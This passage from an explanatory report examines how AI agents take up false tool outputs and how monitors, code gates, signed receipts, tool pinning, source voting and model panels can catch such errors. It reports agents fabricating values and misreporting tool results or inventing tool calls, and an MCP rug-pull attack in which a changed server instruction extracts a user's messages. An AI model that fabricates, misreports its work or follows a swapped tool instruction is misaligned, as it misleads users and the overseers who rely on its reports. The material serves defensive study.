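The models often failed on unaltered tasks too, so the changed value does not account for all of their failures on altered ones. The panel accepted 24.4% of GPT-4o-mini's answers on unaltered tasks and 16.2% on altered ones, compared with 36.0% and 24.3% for o3-mini. On these figures, the change lowered acceptance by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 did better on the altered tasks, which the paper treats as an anomaly.

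Across the nine models, the ability to reject a bad value before the tool runs showed no clear relationship to the ability to recover after the value has gone through, although a sample this small could reveal only a strong one. Gemini-2.0-Flash rejected 95% of the changed values. GPT-4.1-nano rejected 37.5% and, once a bad value had a visible effect, reached a correct answer only 2.9% of the time.

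The paper also tested a program that watches for errors and unsupported numbers while the agent works. The program lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate of wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% and had no significant effect on Gemini-2.0-Flash. The improvement is hard to interpret because the experiment scored answers by matching words, a method that the paper found to agree with human judgement no better than chance.

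*More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied similar mistakes in older models. An incorrect value in a tool call lowered task completion by 13.6 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and by 13.0 points for one with 72 billion. An empty value lowered it by 5.3 points for the smaller model but only 0.2 for the larger one. Xiong and colleagues attribute this contrast between incorrect and empty values to the reasoning needed to spot an incorrect one. A simpler explanation is that an empty value tends to produce an error message.

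### Prompts, reliability labels and training

Yang and colleagues added one instruction at a time to the prompts of six models. These are the adoption rates for plausible false outputs:

| Added instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the output with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| If they conflict, look for independent evidence | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
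| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Asking models to compare the output with their own knowledge made them less accurate when the search results were correct. Average accuracy fell from 94.2% to 90.9%, and one model's fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The instruction to look for independent evidence left accuracy almost unchanged, which makes it the better of the two for general use. Its small effect in the search test is not surprising, since the researchers had altered the other sources too. The test therefore does not show whether a second look helps when a reliable source is available.

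Prompts seem to work best on problems that the agent has already noticed. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to say when data was unavailable and never to invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the operating system denied access, but went from 38% to 40% when the data was partial. In Kraishan's experiment, an instruction to check each tool result did not improve detection.

Reliability labels helped only slightly. When Yang and colleagues marked every search result as having low reliability and told the models to take this into account, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. Without that instruction, the labels had no significant effect. A provider would also need to know which results deserve the label, and it could then leave those results out instead.

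The researchers tried four training methods on three models, with mixed results. The most consistent method was training models to prefer a response that resisted the false output over one that adopted it. This lowered adoption in all three models, but by 4.7 percentage points at most. Fine-tuning on examples of agents that resisted false outputs raised adoption in GPT-OSS-20B from 68.8% to 78.6%. The experiments were small, with 258 training examples in one case and 327 pairs in another, so they are weak evidence about what an AI company could achieve with far more data.

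Better training might work, because the models' internal activity contained information about the fault that did not affect their answers. After a model received an arithmetic tool's output, a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish accepted false outputs from accepted correct ones almost perfectly. Strengthening that signal usually made the models accept false outputs less often, but it improved accuracy in only one of the three models, so rejecting a false number did not always lead to the right one.

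### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor, a second system that watches the agent. After an error appears, a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) reviews each step and can send the agent advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. When the agent submits its final answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

1. Grounding. A program looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs, and objects if none of them appears there.
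2. Surface. If the answer contains no value that the program can check, it asks the agent to restate the result.
3. Recomputation. For sums, averages and counts, the program repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. This happens before the grounding check can reject the answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. Drift. A language model judges whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

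The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. The first three checks use ordinary code because an earlier version, which asked a language model whether an answer looked fabricated, did badly. Of the earlier version's 118 objections, 46 were to wrong answers and 39 were to correct ones.

With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often too, but its correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run to supervise agents that took about 11 steps. Since the supervising model was stronger than any of the agents, some of the gain probably came from its advice rather than the checks.

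The monitor helped much less with partial data, reducing fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Without the drift check, the rate was 40.7%, no better than with no monitor. The monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs because the supervising model responds to errors, and partial data doesn't produce one.

The final checks have the same weakness. In the revenue example, recomputation would add up the same half of the rows and get $32,000, so the answer would pass. An independent check for missing data would compare the row count with a separate record of how many rows the table should contain, provided that record didn't come through the same faulty query.

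### What the tests leave unknown about deployed systems

An adoption rate describes what happens after a false output arrives. The number of false answers also depends on how often that happens:

false answers = tool outputs × share that are false × adoption rate

Suppose an agent looks up 10,000 facts a day and adopts 68% of the false ones. It gives about 7 false answers a day if one lookup in 1,000 returns a false fact, and 340 if one in 20 does. The experiments provide almost no evidence of how often tools return false outputs in practice, because the researchers chose when to introduce faults. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* includes measurements of silent failures in 15 real services, but other services may fail much more or less often.

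Real tasks also differ from the tests in ways that could raise or lower the adoption rate. A real web search often returns sources that disagree, which should make a false answer easier to spot. Companies can also add validation rules, permission limits and detailed instructions that the test agents lacked. But an attacker who studies a particular company could write a more convincing falsehood than an automatic edit would produce. An agent that works for hours may also no longer have the evidence that would expose an early mistake.

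The largest gap may concern private data. The models could answer most of the arithmetic problems and many of the search questions on their own. They were easier to mislead when they couldn't draw on what they knew. The adoption rate for false summaries was 24.0% for well-known papers and 55.4% for papers published after the models' training data ended. In a related test, agents answered questions about long documents using another model's reading report, and adopted 94.7% of the false claims.

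The payment agent is in a similar position, because it has no correct account number of its own for a false one to override.

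## Checking a single signal: format, plausibility, code checks and signatures

The software around the payment agent can catch a wrong account number that the agent would miss. The easiest way is to examine the number before the agent uses it. This requires only the record and sometimes a stored copy of its previous value, so the software can do it on every lookup.

### Five checks on a value

A pharmacy refrigerator should stay between 2 °C and 8 °C. Every five minutes its sensor sends a record with the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit and the time of the reading. In this example, the refrigerator has failed and is at 12 °C. Software can apply five checks to each record, listed here roughly from least to most work to set up and maintain.

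| Check | Rule | What it catches | False reading that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and type | The temperature is a number | "ERR" or an empty field | 999, which this sensor sends when a wire is loose |
| Allowed range | Between −30 °C and 50 °C | 999 | 5.0 °C, from a sensor that someone left in another refrigerator |
| Freshness | Current time − time of reading ≤ 10 minutes | Yesterday's reading | Yesterday's 5.0 °C, re-sent with today's time |
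| Sudden change | \|new value − last accepted value\| ≤ 3 °C | A jump from 5.0 °C to 21.0 °C | 5.0 °C, from a sensor that has stuck |
| Consistency within the record | The Celsius and Fahrenheit values agree | 5.0 °C beside 70 °F | 5.0 °C beside 41 °F, both calculated from one faulty measurement |

The allowed range should cover what the sensor could plausibly measure, and a separate alarm should deal with temperatures that are bad for the medicines. If the pharmacy set the range at 2–8 °C and discarded everything outside it as a sensor fault, the software would throw away the true reading of 12 °C.

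The change check also misses slow drift, because each accepted value becomes the baseline for the next. A sensor that drifts by 0.1 °C per reading passes every time, and after five hours it is wrong by 6 °C. A second comparison, with a reading from the previous day, would catch this.

AI agents can get some of these checks from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. A tool's provider runs a server, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lets a provider publish an output schema, which lists the fields and data types that a tool returns. Servers must follow the schema, and clients should check results against it. In one example, a weather tool's temperature field must contain a number, so 22.5 passes even if the actual temperature is different.

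Support for checking freshness is more limited. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision requires servers to state how long a client may keep a copy of a tool list or a resource such as a file. This time limit doesn't indicate how old the information in the copy is. Including a modification time in a tool output is optional.

### The invoice example

Suppose that each supplier record holds a name, a country, an account number, the "bank details verified" label and the time of the last update, and that all the suppliers bank in the same country. After the faulty synchronisation, the wrong account numbers go through the checks as follows:

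1. Format and type: pass. The numbers have the right length and structure.
2. Allowed range: pass. An account number has no meaningful minimum or maximum, and a payment of $4,000 is ordinary.
3. Freshness: pass. The synchronisation updated the records a few hours ago, so they look newer than usual.
4. Sudden change: fail. The number differs from the one the company last accepted.
5. Consistency within the record: pass. The account is in the supplier's country, and nothing in the record contradicts the label.

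The change check works only if the company keeps the last accepted number where the synchronisation cannot overwrite it. It also cannot distinguish a wrong number from a supplier's new number after a change of bank. If 50 suppliers change banks in a year, the check raises about one alert a week. On the morning after the fault, it would raise 50 in the first hour, and that count alone would suggest a fault in the database. But a fraudster who altered one record would cause only a single alert, which would look like an ordinary change of bank.

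### Rules enforced before an action

A check is of little use if the agent can skip it. A company can tell an agent in its prompt to look for changed account numbers, but the agent may not always comply. The company can enforce the rule more reliably by putting it in ordinary code between the agent and the tool. The code inspects each action the agent requests and either allows it or refuses and tells the agent why.

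Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this approach on the simulated airline customer service desk in the τ²-bench benchmark. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the tools carry out any well-formed request, including ones the policy forbids. If the agent asks to cancel a booking the customer has no right to cancel, the tool cancels it and reports success. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini attempt 50 tasks five times each. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error.

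They then added rules in code, which they call gates. Each gate is a function

*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

and it only reads the database, without changing anything or calling a model. The main set had four gates. They refused cancellations that the policy did not allow, incorrect baggage updates, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent had not yet read.

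With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2). A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, 12.3 points. In the original runs, 176 attempts failed without the gates, and adding the gates led to a net gain of 31 successes. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, up from 8%.

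More than half of the attempts still failed. A gate can stop a wrong action, but the agent still has to find the right one. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

The researchers also measured precision by comparing each refusal with the correct solution to the task. Precision is the share of refusals that blocked an action the correct solution also avoids. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, that was not in the main set.

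| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |

The baggage gate almost always blocked something the agent should have done, so a company should test its rules one at a time. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. That may be right, but removing it from the set of five gates lowered success by only 2 points, less than one would expect. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points.

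A better model may still benefit from gates. GPT-5.2 did much better than GPT-4o-mini, but gates still raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result comes from five attempts per task and was not repeated, and the interval for the improvement almost reaches zero. The researchers also wrote the gates and tested them on the same 50 tasks, and they did not try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests, gates brought no improvement.

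Gates can protect against some false signals. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checks the booking record, not the customer's account. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most one of 16.

If the booking record is false, however, the gate applies the right policy to the wrong facts. A payment gate that looked for the "bank details verified" label would approve every wrong payment in the invoice example. A better rule builds on the change check:

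allow the payment only if the current account number = the last confirmed account number

The company would also have to decide what happens when the gate breaks. Reddy and colleagues' gates are fail-open, so if a gate's code crashes, the action goes ahead. With payments, the company would lose the protection without anyone noticing.

### Hashes and signatures

The change check detects a new account number but gives no evidence of who supplied it. Authentication can provide that evidence, in three steps:

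1. Hash. The issuer runs the data through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one digit gives a completely different one.
2. Signature. The issuer uses a private key, which it keeps secret, to compute a signature from the hash.
3. Verification. The receiver hashes the data that arrived and uses the issuer's public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

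If *m* is the original data, *H* the hash function and *m′* the data that arrived, then

*s* = Sign(private key, *H*(*m*))

accept *m′* only if Verify(public key, *H*(*m′*), *s*) = true

The receiver needs a reliable way to confirm whose public key it is using, usually a certificate from an organisation it already trusts. HMAC takes less computation than a public-key signature, but it uses one shared secret key both to create the code and to check it, so anyone who can check an HMAC can also forge one.

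A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the data and that the data has not changed since. It does not show that the data is true or current. An old, validly signed record will still pass, so the issuer has to include a date or a one-time number in the signed data so that the receiver can reject old copies.

In the invoice example, whether a signature helps depends on when the company signs the record. If the database signs each record as it answers a query, the wrong account numbers will get valid signatures. Suppose instead that the person who confirms a supplier's details signs the name and account number together. When the synchronisation replaces the number, the signature, unlike the label, becomes invalid, and the agent can refuse to pay. The signature would not help if a fraudster had tricked that person into confirming the wrong account.

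### Receipts for tool outputs

Agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned, or describe a tool call that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each call. The program that runs the tools creates the receipt and signs it with an HMAC, using a key the model never sees. The receipt contains hashes of the tool's input and output, the time, the number of results and some extracted facts, such as names and prices. A checker then compares the claims in the model's answer with the receipts. If the model reports five emails and the receipt records three, the checker flags the answer.

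Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. The system detected 91% of the falsehoods, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios, and added about 12 milliseconds per response. The detection rate ranged from 94.2% for invented tool calls to 78.4% for invented sources.

The benchmark had equal numbers of six kinds of falsehood, so the overall detection rate should be the average of the six rates, which is about 87%, not 91%. The HMAC formula, as printed, also leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, so the signature would not protect either. The checker relies on both, and the text says that the signature covers the count.

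False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, where falsehoods are presumably rarer than in the benchmark. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 responses contain a falsehood. At the reported rates, the system would flag about 46 of them, along with 38 of the other 950, so nearly half of the flags would be wrong.

Receipts do not address false tool outputs, since Basu says a receipt will still be valid if the tool returns incorrect data. In the invoice example, a receipt would prove that the agent sent the payment to the account number the database gave it. The company's investigators could then rule out the agent and look at the database, but the receipt would not stop the payment.

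### Pinned tool descriptions

Hashes can also protect the descriptions that models use to choose tools. In a method called pinning, the client stores a hash of a tool's description when someone approves the tool, and rejects the tool if the description's hash later differs.

Pinning addresses the "rug pull", an attack in which a provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warns that an approved server can often change what it does without asking for approval again. In a demonstration it describes, researchers used a malicious server to extract a user's WhatsApp messages. The server presented a harmless instruction at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use. A client that checked the description only at installation would have missed the change. *Systematization of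 Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, recommends checking signatures when the client loads a tool and each time it calls one.

ChatGPT offers business customers a version of pinning. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* explains that once an administrator approves a server, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of its tools and their inputs. Later changes take effect only after an administrator reviews and publishes them. If the live tool no longer matches the snapshot, calls to it can fail, although compatible changes may continue to work. ChatGPT does not alert administrators that a tool needs review, so they may learn of a change only when something stops working.

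A tool's behaviour can change even when its description is pinned. In *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply explains that a published app's tool list is locked at submission but calls still go to the developer's live server. The server could start returning different data under the same description. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed and versioned tool definitions, goes a little further by letting the signed definition include a hash of the tool's technical interface, which would reveal a change in the interface but not in the data that comes through it. If the supplier database were an MCP tool, its description and interface would have been the same before and after the faulty synchronisation.

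### Signing in the Model Context Protocol

As of the July 2026 revision, the core protocol has no standard way to sign a tool's description or its output. The fields it lists for a tool definition include a name, a description and schemas, but no hash or signature. Clients must treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is sensible, but each client has to work out which servers to trust.

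One proposal would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash for every tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design document from a project that is building this feature in advance, lists the proposal as still open on 1 May 2026. It is not among the changes in the July revision. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing every message as well as the tool definitions, with protection against someone re-sending old messages. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit for discussion, and not an adopted standard.

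Signing does not seem close to becoming part of the protocol. The Model Context Protocol roadmap published after the July release has five priority areas, and none mentions signed descriptions or outputs. Its security work concerns the identity of agents and what they may do on a user's behalf. Proposals outside the priority areas can still succeed, but they get less of the reviewers' time. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that the NSA recommends signing and verifying messages. A company that wants to follow this advice has to add the signatures itself or use a third-party product.

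One such product, cMCP, runs its checks in a protected area of the processor and produces signed records of tool calls that outsiders can verify. The records show which tools the agent called and which rules the software applied. Siddique (2026) promotes the project in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* but acknowledges that it is a developer preview and that the records do not yet cover the tool server's response, where a wrong account number would appear.

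### Content credentials for images and video

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, applies the same method to photographs, video and other media. Its content credentials are signed metadata that can record the device or program that made a file and any later edits. The signed data includes a hash of the content, so any unrecorded change to the content makes verification fail.

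Suppose an insurer uses an agent to assess photographs of damaged cars. A valid credential could show which camera took a photograph and when, and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the car belongs to the customer or that the damage is new. Someone could also photograph a screen showing a fake picture, and the camera would sign the result as a genuine photograph.

A missing credential does not prove that a photograph is real or fake. In 2023 Leica began selling a camera that attaches credentials, and in 2024 OpenAI began attaching them to its generated images, but many cameras and programs do not create them. Screenshots do not keep them, and some websites remove them from uploaded files. An insurer that rejected every photograph without a credential would turn away many honest customers. If it instead suspected only the ones that looked artificial, it would again be relying on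 the agent's judgment of how a photograph looks.

A missing signature is more informative in a closed system. If the company in the invoice example signs every supplier record it confirms, an unsigned record may still be correct, but the agent has good reason to hold the payment.

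## How many sources are needed, and how independent they must be

A signature shows who confirmed an account number, but not whether that person made a mistake. To find out, the company needs another source. It could collect each supplier's number from several places and pay the account that most of them give. How much this helps depends on how often the sources are wrong for the same reason.

### The gain from voting

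Suppose the company has three sources. Each is wrong with probability *p*, and an error in one makes an error in another no more likely. The vote can pick a wrong number only if at least two sources are wrong. Any of the three possible pairs can be wrong while the remaining source is right, which has a probability of *p*²(1 − *p*) per pair, or all three can be wrong, with probability *p*³:

P(at least two wrong) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

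If *p* = 1%, this is 3 × 0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.000001 = 0.000298, or about 0.03%, 34 times lower. The payment agent handles 400 invoices a day, so wrong payments would fall from four a day to about one every eight days.

The formula gives an upper limit because two wrong sources may disagree with each other, in which case no account number has a majority and the agent can hold the payment. Unrelated typing errors in long account numbers would almost never match. But on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a supplier is approved, two wrong sources always agree, so the formula is exact.

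### Adding a shared cause

Now suppose that a tenth of each source's errors come from one cause that strikes all three at once, such as a faulty synchronisation that feeds them all. The shared cause has a probability of 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%. The other errors, 0.9% per source, remain independent. The chance that at least two sources are wrong becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × (3 × 0.009² × 0.991 + 0.009³) ≈ 0.00124

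or about 0.12%. The gain over a single source has fallen from 34-fold to 8-fold, and most of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, which extra sources do nothing to reduce. The same calculation for other arrangements gives these upper limits on the chance of paying a wrong account:

| Arrangement | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 1% | 1% |
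| Two sources, hold the payment if they differ | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Three sources, majority vote | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Five sources, majority vote | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Going from three sources to five lowers the risk about 30-fold if their errors are independent, but only by about a fifth if they share errors. The company would do better to keep three sources and halve the shared errors, which would lower the risk to about 0.07%.

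Two sources do well in the table because the agent stops whenever they differ. It can't tell which source is right, so each disagreement causes a delay. If their errors were independent, the sources would differ on about 2% of invoices, or eight a day. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that also stopped when their sources disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Both systems could respond safely without knowing which program was right. A third source is worth much more when stopping is dangerous.

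### Attackers who choose what to corrupt

The probabilities above describe errors that happen by chance. A fraudster who can edit two of the three sources will enter the same false number in both. The chance of a wrong majority is then close to 100%, however rarely the sources were wrong in the past.

Against an attacker, it makes more sense to count. If up to *f* sources may be false, the true ones can outvote them only if there are at least *f* + 1 of those:

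sources needed = *f* + (*f* + 1) = 2*f* + 1

Tolerating one false source requires three sources in total, and tolerating two requires five. The number of false sources to plan for, *f*, is the number an attacker could corrupt, which may exceed the number of break-ins. If one administrator's password opens five databases, *f* is 5.

The formula also assumes that someone trustworthy sees all the answers and counts them. Agreement is harder to reach when several parties must make the same decision by exchanging messages, because a dishonest party can tell different things to different people. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe this as a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants, when some of the generals may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With a commander,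 two lieutenants and one traitor, this is impossible:

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because that was the loyal commander's order.
2. The commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports this. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so he must attack again.
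3. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must follow the order he received directly, and retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have done different things.

A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received and follows the majority of the three versions he then has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct versions and at most one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants compare the same three versions and reach the same result. In general, the group needs 3*f* + 1 members to cope with *f* traitors.

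Signatures remove the requirement that more than two thirds of the generals be loyal. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, a lieutenant can't misreport it, and a commander who signs two different orders can be caught. "The Byzantine Generals Problem" (Lamport et al., 1982) shows that a solution then exists for any number of generals and traitors. However, agreement doesn't make the order a good one. Ten agents that exchange signed messages could all agree on the wrong account number if they got it from the same database.

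### Programs written separately

One way to seek independence is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the versions vote on the output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two US universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

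Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes, often in the harder parts of the problem. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot about 180°.

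Voting would still have cut failures about 19-fold. The published counts imply that at least two of three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 tests in a million, while the average single program failed on 702. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed on only about one test in a million.

Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics made inaccurate statements about the experiment. The original paper made the fairly modest claim that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and that the result may not carry over to other programs.

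### Two air traffic failures

On 28 August 2023, the UK's main air traffic control company lost automatic processing of flight plans for six hours. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to one valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included a waypoint (a named point on a route) with the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. When the software searched for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace, it matched DVL to Deauville in France, which has the same code. The flight then appeared to leave the UK before entering it.

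The primary system disconnected itself to avoid sending controllers data that looked corrupt. The backup took over, received the same flight plan, hit the same error and disconnected too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds of the plan's arrival. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with about 800 in a typical busy hour. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the panel estimates the total cost at £75–100 million.

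The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but they ran the same software on the same hardware. NATS (the air traffic company) and the manufacturer told the panel that the backup was mainly there for hardware faults, and it might well have worked against one. NATS's own investigation found that its requirements included logic that would have dealt with the problem, but the manufacturer had inadvertently left it out of the code. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018, but that record was no evidence that the main system and the backup would fail separately.

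A backup with separately written software might have read the plan correctly, although Knight and Leveson's results suggest that another programmer could also have missed the duplicate code. The company said the main obstacle was the cost of developing such software and proving it safe. A cheaper precaution would have been not to pass the backup the plan that had stopped the primary. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the system should have been designed this way, but also said that it must not lose any plan, because later messages may amend it.

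In the January 2023 outage of the US system that sends pilots notices of problems such as a closed runway, the shared part was the data. According to the FAA (2023), contractors accidentally deleted files while correcting synchronisation between the live database and a backup. Nolen told US senators in *Written Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration* that there were three backup databases in two cities. Technicians switched to a backup, but problems persisted, and the FAA stopped all departures for almost two hours. Fortune (2023), citing an unnamed source, reports that the backup didn't work because it was trying to read the same damaged data.

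The agency has since added a delay to the synchronisation to keep bad data from reaching a backup. This helps only if someone notices the fault before the delay runs out. If the company in the invoice example had kept a backup that ran an hour behind, the wrong account numbers would still have reached it before the agent started work at nine.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) notes that cheap machine-written code has led people to experiment with N-version programming again. Companies can also have one language model check another's work. How well either approach works depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

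*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement probably comes from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which might fool independent people too, but agreement on a wrong answer has the same effect on a vote whatever its cause.

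Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more similar as capabilities rose. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct.

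Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *k* models have an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, then

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than its best member (71.8%) and far below the 94% or so expected of independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People often disagree about such sentences, so these results may be worse than they would be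 for plain facts.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a legal test. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no way to identify which one.

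How much models fail together also depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no way of voting or choosing between them could get more than 94.8% right. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. The paper also shows that correlations between pairs of models, which Kohli's formula uses, are not enough to determine how often all the models fail at once.

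Some evidence suggests that leading models still make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check agents' work against lists of requirements. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues, who looked only at questions both models got wrong. It also doesn't show that the models err independently. If overlap means the share of a pair's errors that both models made, two independent models that each erred 10% of the time would have an overlap of about 5%.

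A different model can therefore be a useful second reviewer, at least if it is a good one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that produced the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come partly from using a more capable reviewer. A lightweight model was no better as the second reviewer than the original model. The study is small, and its records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output.

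Making models work in different ways also helps a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they shared the same error 25.2% of the time if they were written in the same formal language and 21.9% if they were written in different ones. On another set of tasks, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using a different type of checker may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, tended to make the same errors as language models.

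All these figures concern mistakes that models make when the material is sound. If the material is false, changing the model may achieve little. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted planted search answers 68% of the time on average. Two models that did so independently would both accept the same falsehood in about 46% of cases (0.68 × 0.68), and more often if their errors were correlated. In the invoice example, two models could read the database perfectly and both report the wrong account number. The company would gain more from giving the checker different evidence than from using a different model.

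### A test of independence

To judge whether two sources are independent, the company can list what each depends on under five headings: data, vendors, code, credentials and models. Anything on both lists is a way for one fault to corrupt both sources. For the supplier database, the comparison might look like this:

| Possible check | What it shares with the database route | What could corrupt both |
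|---|---|---|
| A second model reads the same record | Data | The faulty synchronisation |
| The backup database | Data, vendor, code and perhaps credentials | The synchronisation, a software bug or a stolen password |
| The payment agent reads the number on the invoice | Model | A mistake by the agent when it compares the numbers |
| The bank's record of last month's payment | Data, if that payment used the database | A false number that entered the database before then |
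| A call to the supplier, on the number in the signed contract | Credentials, if the same password opens the contract files | Someone who can edit both |

A check can still be useful when it has a shared item. Looking at the bank's record takes much less work than phoning every supplier, so the company could phone only when that record and the database differ.

The list would have exposed the shared code in the UK and the shared data in the US. It would have missed the problem in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where the students wrote their programs separately but misunderstood the same things. To find dependence of that kind, the company can run both sources on cases with known answers and compare

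P(both wrong) ÷ (P(first wrong) × P(second wrong))

The result is about 1 for independent sources and higher for sources that tend to fail together.

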